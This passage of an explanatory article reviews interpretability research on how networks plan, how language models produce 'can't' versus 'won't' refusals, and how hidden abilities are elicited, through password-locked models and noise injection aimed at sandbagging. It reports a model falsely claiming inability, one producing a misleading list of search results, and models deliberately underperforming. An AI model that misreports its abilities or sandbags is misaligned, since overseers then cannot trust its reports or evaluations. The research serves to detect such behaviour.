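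Each part needs a causal test, and the test of the final cause matters most for telling unwillingness from inability. If the agent drops the edit because it predicts that it will be denied permission, changing that prediction should restore the edit. The logic is the same as in steering the tank's ceiling and the pump's maximum separately.

### A network that pushes boxes

In the game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box sits on a target. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the inner workings of a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without being given a planning procedure or a model of the rules, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 for taking a box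 off a target and 0.1 for every step.

The network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of activations with one number for each square of the board, so researchers can lay it over the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and classed 59 as path channels, which store future moves. A high number on a square in a "box right" channel means the network will push a box right when one is on that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover 10 to 50 moves ahead, so the network can store two pushes for the same square at different times.

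The network builds plans using kernels, small grids of learned weights that combine each square's activations with those of its neighbours. Some kernels detect boxes and targets and start paths beside them, and others extend those paths. In a "box right" channel, a forward kernel copies the activation one square to the right, where the box would be after the push, and a backward kernel copies it one square to the left, where the box would have come from. Turning kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, but their weights are smaller, so paths run straight until something stops them. One path grows forward from the box and another backward from the target, and the plan is complete when they meet.

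Activations can also be negative. Taufeeque and colleagues approximate the activation h on a square as

h = o · tanh(μ + i · j)

Here μ is a constant, i and o lie between −1 and 1, and j lies between 0 and 1. The network computes i, j and o from the board and nearby activations. At a wall, o becomes strongly negative. For example, if o is −0.8 and the tanh term is 0.5, h is −0.4. The extension kernels then apply the same weights to −0.4 as to +0.4, so a negative value spreads along a path just as the path did.

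To check that the path channels carry the plan, the team erased what those channels had stored from earlier steps. This cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. In a test using 10,000 recorded moves, the team also edited activations to make the player take a different move. This worked 86.3% of the time when they edited the box channels and 53.2% of the time when they edited the channels for the player's path. The team attributes the lower rate to the player's path channels mattering only when the player isn't pushing a box.

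Edits based on probes from earlier work succeeded 82.5% of the time for boxes and 20.7% for the player. The team says those probes gave weight to channels that correlated with the plan but didn't drive it.

### One board with two routes

One of the team's test boards shows how the network abandons a blocked route. The backward chain starts at the target and reaches a junction, D1, where it can continue upwards or turn left. A box on the upward branch would travel down towards the target, and a box on the left branch would travel right. The kernels for going straight are stronger, so the chain continues upwards in the "down" channel to D2, where it meets a wall. It then turns into the "right" channel and meets a second wall at D3.

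The activation at D3 turns negative, and the forward kernels carry this negative value back towards D2. The failing path weakens until "down" no longer dominates at D1. A new chain then grows along the left branch and meets the chain from the box.

All four parts of a trace are present. The option is the chain through D2, and its predicted outcome is the series of squares the box would pass through. The strength of the activations serves as a score, and the wall at D3 causes the rejection. To test that cause, Taufeeque and colleagues flipped the sign of the negative values near D3. The network then kept the failing route and tried to join the two chains through the wall.

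They ran the same test on moments from 512 levels when a path activation fell by more than half in one step, after a neighbouring square had gone negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in the long-range channels and 48.9% in the short-range ones. A plausible reason for the lower figure is that negative values have other uses in the short-range channels.

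One of these uses is competition between routes. On each square, the short-range channels for different directions suppress one another. On a board with two equally good routes, a slight early advantage let one route shut down the other within two steps. When the team deleted the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. The network had dropped a workable route only because the other was slightly stronger.

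The team also found that longer routes did not have weaker activations, even though the network loses points for every step. Shorter routes usually win because their chains finish growing sooner. When the team gave the network a head start on a 13-square route and a 7-square route, leaving two squares to fill in on each, it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter one. Someone who only watched the network play would have concluded that it preferred short routes. A network could keep to a limit on route length in the same way, without representing length.

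The team found similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starts. But they could not label 21 of the channels, and they cannot explain when the network switches from one box to another or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes the network's route.

### Plans formed and revised in parallel

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to study a Sokoban network of the same design. For each square, one probe predicts which way the next box will leave it, and another predicts which side the player will next enter it from. Either probe can also predict that this will never happen. The readings for all the squares make a map of the plan, which the team could redraw after each internal pass.

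The maps show several routes growing at once, from different boxes and targets. They also show the network changing its plans. In one level, it first planned to push two boxes to the same target. One of these boxes could reach only that target, and within two more passes the network had changed its plan to send the other box to a different one.

To test whether the maps affected the network's behavior, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player, and 200 with a short and a long path for a box. They added the "never" direction to the activations for squares on the short path and, at the start of the long path, added a direction that pointed along it. The player took the long path in 90–99% of levels, depending on the layer, compared with 28–34% when the team used random directions. Boxes took it in 56–81% of levels, compared with 4–32% for random directions.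 The team thus made the network drop a route that worked, and knew the cause because they had supplied it. But the "never" direction encodes only that the network won't use a square, not why.

Another set of levels tested whether the network would give up an immediate gain. One box stood beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target were at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the target earned a point at once but sealed the corridor. With no extra time, the network often made this push when the corridor was long. When the team held the player still for a few steps, the backward search could reach the entrance, and the network planned to push the box aside. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed no extra steps for corridors 2 squares long and three for corridors 14 squares long. The push was possible, but a plan that began with it could not finish the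 level, so the network was still dropping a plan because it would fail.

Bush and colleagues also changed the walls partway through a level, which came close to testing what happens when someone supplies a missing ability. When they blocked a planned route, the network found another in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched in three of five examples and kept to the old route in the other two. They suspect that it treats some plans as complete and stops searching. Ten hand-made examples are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that an agent that gains the ability to pass a limit might still stay within it simply because it has stopped looking for options.

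### Rhyming words in a language model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million features, few of which are active at a time. They then graphed how the active features strengthened one another on a given prompt.

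In one prompt, the team asked the model for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote this line, features for the rhyming sound were active, and they activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" and changed the words leading up to it. The team could change the last word by intervening at the line break, but not at the other tokens they tried.

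In 25 other poems, injecting features for "rabbit" or "green" led the model to end its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts this kind of planning with improvisation, in which the model would choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

The result resembles the Sokoban board with two good routes. "Habit" was workable, since the model wrote a sensible line for it once "rabbit" was suppressed, but "rabbit" was the stronger candidate. The experiment doesn't show why. The carrot probably helped, but the interventions changed the candidate words and the rhyming sounds, so they didn't test what ranked one word above the other.

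Lindsey and colleagues also found that just before the model writes "rabbit", a feature in a late layer becomes active and lowers the probability of that word, though the model still writes it. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure. A researcher who found only this feature while looking for causes of rejection could mistake it for a decision against the word.

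Evidence from openly available models is mixed. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count something as a plan only if it causes a later word and shapes the words before it. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, the largest whose features they studied, features for "accountant" helped the model choose "an" over "a". When the Qwen-3 models wrote couplets, they often picked a rhyme ahead of time but seldom shaped the earlier words to fit it.

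Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced the activations at a poem's line break with activations from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B then used the new rhyme in the second line in 63% of samples at the best layer. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, although a probe could decode the rhyme at the line break in both models.

By contrast, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, call implicit planning universal after steering rhymes in 23 open models. Part of the disagreement comes from where they steered. They used either the line break or the last word of the first line, whichever worked better, and the last word determines the rhyme in any case. Their better evidence comes from a test in which they gave each model its own second line without the last word, and without the first line. The models supplied the intended rhyme more often than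 chance, so the earlier words in the second line had already made it more likely.

### Dropping a workable plan at a limit

Unlike the networks in all of these cases, an unwilling network would represent a plan, predict that it would work, and drop it because it would cross a limit. A brief search found no published work that traces this in a planning agent. The closest examples are the refusals that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a refusal need not involve a plan.

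A researcher could try to produce such a trace in Sokoban by painting some squares and deducting points each time a box crosses them. If a trained network avoided those squares, the researcher could look for negative activations on them, make those activations positive, and see whether the route across the squares reappeared.

Even if it did, the researcher might not learn why the network had avoided the paint. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, a negative activation at a wall rules out an impossible push, as a model of the game's rules would, and also makes every route that leads there less favored, as an estimate of value would. If painted squares produced the same negative activation, a single quantity inside the network would represent both "this can't work" and "this isn't worth it", and tracing its effect on a plan would give the same result in both cases.

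The researcher would therefore need separate evidence of what the network predicts. If the network still represents a box as landing on the painted square after a push, but drops the route anyway, it is rejecting something it represents as possible.

The choice of training levels also matters. If some levels can be finished only by crossing paint, and the reward for finishing outweighs the penalty for crossing, training favours treating paint differently from a wall. An absolute limit, where crossing is never worthwhile, creates much less pressure to do so. The best moves are then the same for paint and walls in every training level, and the network could learn to handle them identically. The strictest limits may therefore be the hardest to recognise as limits by examining the network's internals.

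### Why large models are harder

Taufeeque and colleagues knew the network's goal, could map its channels onto the board, and could read the rules for extending a plan from its weights. Those rules apply on every board, whereas each graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku describes a single prompt. Nothing in a language model corresponds to squares on a board. An agent that works for hours also produces many tokens and may drop its plan at any of them.

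The graphs also describe the imitation network, which reproduces the original imperfectly. They take as given the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. A graph could therefore show that information about a limit reached the token where the model made its choice, without explaining why the model retrieved it. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how the model finds opposites such as "small" and "large", their graphs could not show a crucial step that worked by changing attention.

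Failing to find features for an option also doesn't prove that the model never considered it. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may have improvised, or the imitation network may have lacked the right features. If an agent stayed within a limit, the same uncertainty would make it hard to tell whether it never considered exceeding the limit or considered doing so and decided against it.

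Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Maar and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot repeat the work because the model is closed. Training a similar tool for even a modest open model takes days on an expensive processor.

Patching takes less work, but the experimenter has to know what to patch. Ma and Rui looked for the parts of Gemma-3-27B that carry the rhyme to the line break. They started with attention heads, which are among the units that move information between tokens, and replaced the output of one head at a time. No single replacement had a measurable effect, but replacing five heads together changed the rhyme in 46% of samples. As in the maze study, changing one part at a time can miss an effect that several parts have together.

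Lindsey and colleagues accept that their method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety. They write that finding no problem in a model would be only very modest evidence that the model is not dangerous.

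## What differs inside a language model between "I can't" and "I won't"?

In 2025, Anthropic published some odd replies from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A tester asked whether, morality aside, the model was "physically" able to draw a given thing using text characters, without asking it to draw anything. Claude 3 Sonnet said it could draw a cat, a mango or a person skiing. When the tester asked about a bomb, tear gas or one person bullying another, it said it couldn't draw with text characters at all.

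The denial was false, and something about the subject had prompted it. Anthropic selected the published examples. In about three-quarters of the pairs it tried, the answer switched from "can" to "can't" when the subject was unpleasant, and it found none that switched the other way. The effect depended on the wording of the question, and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't show it. Anthropic makes no strong claim about how common such replies are or what causes them.

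A model's "I can't" may also be true and still depend on the subject of the request. Claude 3.5 Haiku had no internet access, yet when a tester asked it to search the code-sharing site GitHub for "delicious fish", it produced a misleading list of projects. When asked to search for "rotten fish", it apologised that it couldn't search GitHub. The apology was accurate, but checking its accuracy would not explain why the model gave it only for the second request.

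Developers train models to refuse requests they cannot fulfil and requests they should not. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) divides each kind of refusal into categories, 16 in all, and a single reply can belong to several. Because the wording of a refusal is a poor guide to its cause, researchers have studied how models compute the two kinds.

### How a model comes to reply that it can't answer

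Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model didn't recognise the name and apologised that it could find no record of him. In the graph for this prompt, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features are active by default because features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate them, and features for unfamiliar names activate them further.

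When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". The team tested this by strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, and the model then named sports apparently at random, including chess. When they weakened the same features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

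Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question was not enough to make the model refuse. Most of the effects also required steering well beyond the features' normal strength, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

The signal that switches off "can't answer" tracks familiarity rather than knowledge. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name. When the team suppressed these features strongly enough, the model refused to answer.

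Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar signals in openly available models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one from Meta's Llama 3.1 family. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest, then scored each feature by how well it separated the two groups:

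score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

A feature that is active for 90% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for detecting known entities. Reversing the subtraction gives its score for detecting unknown ones. The team ranked features by their lowest score across the four entity types and chose the top ones, which ruled out features that only recognised, say, famous films. The best features were in the middle layers. The "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men".

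Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every question about unknown entities, where its usual refusal rate was lower and varied by entity type. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, while strengthening the "known" feature reduced them only slightly. All the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. The features came from the base model, the version before developers train it to act as an assistant. Ferrando and colleagues infer that this later training, called fine-tuning, reused an existing recognition signal.

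Strengthening the "unknown" feature can also produce a false "I can't". Gemma normally answers that the basketball player LeBron James was born in Akron, Ohio. With the feature strengthened, it replied that it couldn't provide real-time information such as birthplaces. Some attention heads retrieve facts about a name by attending to it, and they attended less to a known name when the feature was strong. A mistaken signal of ignorance can therefore interfere with recall itself, not just the wording of the reply. This is still a withheld ability, because the model can state the fact when the feature isn't strengthened.

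Asking the model whether it was sure it knew an entity was less revealing. It leaned towards "yes" even for entities it didn't know, and steering shifted its answer only slightly.

### From a harmful request to a refusal

Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it refuses to write one for using them together because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for particular dangers activate more general "harmful request" features, which activate features that promote a refusal. The first sign of the refusal in the text is the word "I", which begins most of this model's refusals.

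Features for particular dangers mostly respond to ordinary text, and a set of features trained only on such text contained very few for refusal. The team suspects that the model learned about many kinds of harm during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connected them to a common refusal.

The two routes start from opposite defaults. The "can't answer" features are active unless recognition suppresses them, whereas the harm route stays inactive until the model detects a danger. In one test, the prompt hid a dangerous word in the initials of several harmless words and asked the model to put the letters together and explain how to make what they spelled. The model wrote the word out letter by letter without first combining the letters internally. It then started to comply, and refused only after finishing a sentence, when its own text had activated the "harmful request" features. This resembles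 a trained block that depends on cues, since the model began to comply while the cues were missing.

### Comparing the two refusals on matched prompts

Differences between graphs for separate prompts may come from the subject as well as from the reason for refusing. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, reduced this problem by writing sets of four closely matched prompts. One of their examples asks for a phone number each time:

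| Reason for refusing | Prompt the model should refuse | Control it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't know | The number of a character in a novel | The number of the Library of Congress |
| The model shouldn't help | The number of a named person in the user's building | The number of the building's management office |

The team used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They also fine-tuned a copy of each, first on knowledge refusals and then on safety refusals, for a total of six models. Of 269 finished sets, they kept the 213 for which all six models refused both prompts in the middle column and answered both controls.

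#### Shared and specific parts

For each set, the team recorded the activations h at the last token of each prompt, just before the model begins its reply. They subtracted the control's activations from those of the prompt it matched and averaged the differences over all the sets. This gives one direction for knowledge refusals, d_K, and one for safety refusals, d_S, at each layer:

d_K = average of [h(knowledge prompt) − h(its control)]

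d_S = average of [h(safety prompt) − h(its control)]

Dividing each direction by its length gives u_K and u_S, which both have length 1. Their alignment is

c = u_K · u_S

The cosine similarity, c, is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. At the layer where it was highest, c ranged from 0.699 to 0.794 across the six models. The angle between the directions was therefore roughly 37 to 46 degrees, in a space where two random directions would be almost perpendicular.

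The common direction m lies halfway between the two:

m = (u_K + u_S) / |u_K + u_S|

The shared part of the knowledge direction is its projection onto m, and the specific part is whatever remains:

shared part = (u_K · m) m

specific part = u_K − (u_K · m) m

The same formulas apply to u_S. Son and colleagues report that the shared parts have lengths of 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific parts 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths add no evidence beyond the alignment c, because the shared length is always √((1 + c)/2) and the specific length √((1 − c)/2). An alignment of 0.70, for example, gives 0.92 and 0.39. The two specific parts are also exact opposites, so moving towards "I can't know" along the line they share always means moving away from "I shouldn't help", regardless of how the network uses either part.

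Training results, which don't rely on these directions, suggest that the two kinds of refusal are linked. Fine-tuning on knowledge refusals alone made all three models refuse more of a standard set of harmful requests. The share refused rose from 21% to 31% in Llama, from 12% to 24% in Qwen and from 57% to 70% in Gemma.

#### Unequal transfer

The team then trained probes to tell refused prompts from their controls. Probes trained on safety refusals were right 80–86% of the time on knowledge refusals, about as often as on new safety refusals. Probes trained on knowledge refusals were right 95–96% of the time on knowledge refusals but only 58–63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The gap persisted in two newer models, after fine-tuning in the opposite order, and in a second dataset of 125 matched sets.

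Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals depend more on the shared component. A simpler explanation is that the knowledge prompts also contain signs of danger. They cover the same 20 categories as the safety prompts, most of them sensitive, such as stalking, malware and hazardous chemicals. Knowledge prompts ask about a fictional target but may keep the alarming topic, and the instructions for writing controls call for removing harmful intent as well as fictional targets. A probe that detects danger would then work on both kinds of refusal, while one that detects fictional targets would work only on knowledge refusals.

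The controls could also inflate the alignment. In the example, both refused prompts name an individual and both controls name an institution. The instructions recommended public institutions for both kinds of control, so the shared direction may partly represent the difference between individuals and institutions.

Steering provides some evidence that both directions affect refusal. When the team added either one to the activations for control prompts, refusals generally increased. The effect was strong in the fine-tuned Llama model, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma.

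#### Where the grounds separate

To find where the two refusals diverge, the team took the knowledge-specific part at the final layer and measured how far each average difference extended along it at every layer. Both measurements stayed near zero through most of the network, then separated sharply in the last few layers.

The measurement itself produces some of this pattern. At the final layer, the knowledge difference must be positive along that line and the safety difference negative, because the specific parts are opposites. The measurement also uses the full length of each difference, which makes late separations look larger because activations in these networks tend to grow from layer to layer. The separation was still concentrated in later layers when the team used reference directions from several other layers, though growing activations could also contribute to that.

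The words that each direction promotes are easier to interpret. At the final layer of the fine-tuned Llama model, the common direction favoured "sorry" and "regret" and suppressed "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" and "based" on the knowledge side from words such as "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side.

A less prominent result matters more for telling unwillingness from inability. The team trained probes to distinguish knowledge refusals from safety refusals and measured them by AUROC. This is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The probes beat versions trained on shuffled labels by only about 0.11, while the margin was about 0.45 for probes that detected refusals of either kind. The average activations for the two kinds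 of refusal differ clearly in late layers, but a probe could barely tell which kind a single prompt had produced.

### If the commitment comes before the reason

Son and colleagues describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the network first commits to refusing through the shared component, and later layers specify whether it lacks knowledge or must not help.

If they are right, the reason a model gives for refusing may not be the actual reason. In the case of the cat and the bomb, the unpleasant subject may have triggered Claude 3 Sonnet's refusal, and later layers may then have worded it as a lack of knowledge. The question was about ability, so "I can't" would have been a natural way to continue. This is only a hypothesis, because nobody has published a trace of that reply.

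It would also limit what a probe at the last token can add. In the middle layers, such a probe might detect that a refusal of either kind is coming. In the late layers, it might detect the reason the model is about to give, but anyone could learn that by reading the reply.

Something must still cause the network to commit, and the other studies suggest looking for that cause at earlier tokens. Ferrando and colleagues found their recognition signals at the last token of the name, while Son and colleagues read only the end of the prompt. For the bomb drawing, a researcher could trace the refusal back to see whether it depends on features for danger or for missing abilities, then test the result by suppressing each group of features in turn.

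It is uncertain whether the model commits to refusing before the grounds for refusal separate, as proposed. High alignment in the early and middle layers shows that the two average differences point in similar directions there, which could happen before the network has committed to anything. In the fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models, the attention heads that contributed most to the common direction were in the last fifth of the network, where the grounds supposedly separate. Showing that commitment comes first would require finding a layer after which changing the perceived reason no longer changes whether the model refuses.

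### A right answer that the model fails to select

A model can refuse without appearing to. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They present the results as preliminary.

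The score is close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model that used its knowledge to avoid every right answer would score near zero, so the score suggests that the model is doing something cruder than deliberate deception.

Goel and colleagues considered three explanations: the harmful statement might change which answer the model treats as correct, a late step might reverse the answer after the model has selected it, or the refusal mechanism might interfere with the selection. In about 93% of cases, a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right answer than on the wrong one, which is evidence against the first explanation.

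To test the other two, the team examined the attention heads that normally pick out the answer. An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens, and copies information from the tokens that match best. On ordinary questions, a query feature representing the need for an answer matches a key feature representing the correct one. When the harmful statement was present, these heads often attended more to the wrong answer, so the selection had already gone wrong before any late step could reverse it.

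The interference came mainly from one query feature, which the team named "refuse and redirect". It usually becomes active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Here it lowered attention to phrases that activated features for harm, and the right answer to these questions was apparently often such a phrase. It had almost no direct interaction with the "correct answer" feature. Weakening "refuse and redirect" brought accuracy back to 93%.

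Weakening the harm feature on the right answer did not reliably help. Strengthening it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%, presumably because both answers then drew less attention. The network seems to miss the right answer because it attends less to phrases that look harmful, not because it identifies the answer and then avoids it.

This is a withheld ability, since the model answers correctly once the interference is gone. Ferrando and colleagues got a different result when they asked Gemma for the date of birth of Wilson Brown, an athlete who doesn't exist. Gemma refused at first, then invented a date when they strengthened the "known" feature. The answers a model gives once the obstacle is removed are better evidence about ability than its refusals, but only if there is a way to check them.

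### Many features, one effective control

Refusals have many causes, but a single change can often control them. Lindsey and colleagues traced 200 varied harmful requests and found several dozen features that repeatedly contributed to refusals. The features fell into loose groups, which suggests that the mechanism is more complicated than a single yes-or-no test. Lindsey and colleagues also cite work that describes refusal directions as forming a cone rather than a single line.

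However, Ferrando and colleagues build on a 2024 study in which Arditi and colleagues found that one direction mediates whether a model refuses harmful requests. The multiple-choice experiment shows how both findings could hold. Goel and colleagues suspect that the model gathers signs of harm across many features and layers, so weakening one of them has little effect. The signs then act through "refuse and redirect", which the team could disable at a single layer.

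Son and colleagues' 2026 steering results are consistent with this. In the fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models, the knowledge direction increased refusals on the controls for safety prompts, and the safety direction increased refusals on the controls for knowledge prompts. When the parts specific to each direction were added separately to one matched pair, the stated reason changed. These outputs illustrate the idea, but there are too few to show how reliably it works.

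If an intervention works on every refusal, its success doesn't show why the model refused in a particular case. If removing a direction shared across refusals makes a coding agent edit files outside its folder, the agent was able to edit them and something had stopped it. The cause might have been a trained block, a low estimate of its own abilities, or an objection to the outcome.

### Believed inability and actual inability

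A model that gives up because it expects to fail may be wrong about its abilities. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied this with four-option factual questions. They first measured each model's confidence in its answer when it had to choose one. They then added a fifth option, to abstain, and warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

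OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. The team had measured its confidence before giving it the option to abstain, so that option could not have lowered its confidence. This confidence predicted abstentions much better than the difficulty of the questions did. GPT-4o was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%, and raising confidence by 10 percentage points cut the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

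To test for causation, the team steered Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They averaged its activations on 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence, did the same for 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence, and steered along the difference between the two averages. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. At the strongest settings, steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%.

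Accuracy on the questions the model answered fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence one. But it answered so many more questions at high confidence that the share of all questions it got right rose from about 20% to 50%. About half of the additional answers were right, twice the rate expected from guessing among four options. The model was therefore able to answer many of the questions it abstained from at low confidence.

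The team estimates that about 67% of the steering effect came from shifting confidence away from abstaining and towards the real options. This estimate deserves little weight. The team chose the high- and low-confidence questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the steering direction may partly encode the choice to abstain. The model also always picked the option it gave the highest probability, so the shift in confidence meant to explain the choice is almost the same thing as the choice. The GPT-4o results are only correlational, but they avoid this problem.

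Kumaran and colleagues also used linear probes on Gemma 3 27B's activations just before it answered. The probes accounted for 58% of the variation in the model's confidence, as measured from its output probabilities. They were much worse at predicting whether its answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.59. The part of their correctness signal that was independent of confidence predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than guessing. Abstention tracked the model's confidence, and the researchers found no sign in the probe results that it also depended on a separate, more accurate estimate of correctness.

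This may not be true of other models. GPT-4o's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for Gemma 3 27B. In a much smaller Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature related to missing information that predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73, but on easier kinds of facts. The questions for Gemma 3 27B were hard, and their wrong options were meant to be plausible.

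Together, these studies cover most of the ways in which ability and an internal signal can agree or disagree:

| Is the model able to answer? | Internal signal | Likely reply | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Familiar name | A right answer | Michael Jordan's sport |
| Yes | Unfamiliar name or low confidence | "I can't" or an abstention | LeBron James's birthplace, after steering |
| Yes | Harm | A refusal or a wrong answer | Questions that follow a harmful statement |
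| No | Unfamiliar name | An accurate "I can't" | Michael Batkin's sport |
| No | Familiar name | A confident mistake | A paper by Andrej Karpathy |

The models in the second and fourth rows can give the same reply because of the same signal, although only the model in the fourth row lacks the ability. Similarly, the coding agent might stay in its folder because it predicts that the system will deny permission, whether or not that prediction is right. Finding the prediction in its activations would explain the agent's restraint, but a researcher would still need to check the permissions. If the prediction were wrong, the agent would already be able to leave the folder, and a more encouraging prompt might be enough to make it do so.

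## Can a withheld ability be told from a missing one?

If a more encouraging prompt gets the coding agent to edit a file outside its folder, the agent was already able to make such edits. If the prompt has no effect, the agent may lack the ability, or the tester may have picked the wrong prompt. The same is true of all elicitation, which means prompting or training a model to show its full ability. One success can establish that an ability exists, provided the prompting or training didn't supply it, but a failure doesn't establish that the ability is missing.

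Suppose an intervention produces a given improvement with probability r in a model that has the ability and with probability f in a model that lacks it. A success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by r/f, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − r)/(1 − f). If r is 0.5 and f is 0.01, a tester who starts at even odds should give the ability a 98% chance after a success and still a 34% chance after a failure.

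If a model still fails after an intervention meant to bring out a hidden ability, the failure is good evidence that the ability is missing only when r, the rate at which the intervention recovers hidden abilities, is close to 1. Researchers can estimate r on test models that have a known hidden ability. They also need to keep f low, which is the rate at which models that lacked the ability succeed after the intervention. This is a separate problem, because it requires an intervention that doesn't teach the skill.

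### Revealing a skill or teaching it

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it performs well with the prompts the tester used. It possesses the ability if it would perform well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the ability. For translating French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because a reasonable prompt that nobody has tried might work.

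Training is harder to classify than prompting because enough examples can teach a model a great deal. Greenblatt and colleagues note that when fine-tuning undoes a model's safety training, it isn't always clear whether the fine-tuning has revealed an ability or restored a lost one. To help judge whether a model without the skill could have learned it from the intervention alone, a tester can try the same intervention on a model known to lack the skill and test the trained model on problems unlike the training examples.

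### Test models with a password

To study elicitation, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and poorly when it didn't. Researchers can use the password to confirm that a model has the ability, then try to bring it out without the password and measure how much of it they recover.

On programming and mathematics problems, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise.

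One solved problem can hardly teach a model to program, so the training must mostly have revealed an ability the model already had. Further evidence is that training on one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, even when the team had locked each area with a different password.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model provided them, the locked model ended up better than it but often far below its own hidden level. This is a problem for testing very capable systems, whose hidden abilities may exceed anything their testers can demonstrate.

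Testers who can't demonstrate a skill may still be able to recognise right answers and reward them. Such training, called reinforcement learning, also often recovered the hidden ability, but only if the locked model sometimes answered correctly by default. One locked model was so poor at mathematics by default that it produced too few good solutions to learn from. If a model never answers correctly, there is nothing to reward, whether it is hiding the ability or lacks it.

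These locks may also be unusually easy to undo, since the team added them to models that already had the skill. In a comparison using very small networks, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards, though still only a small number. But if a model hides an ability for reasons that depend on context in complicated ways, an r estimated from password-locked models may be too high.

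### Noise in the weights

Random numbers contain no information about arithmetic, so a model that gets better at arithmetic when someone adds random numbers to its weights must already have had the skill. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) builds a test on this idea. Noise should almost always make an honest model worse. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt whatever holds performance down before it destroys the skill.

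The team tested each model with up to 100 strengths of noise and repeated the whole sweep five times. They then calculated an improvement ratio,

φ = m / b

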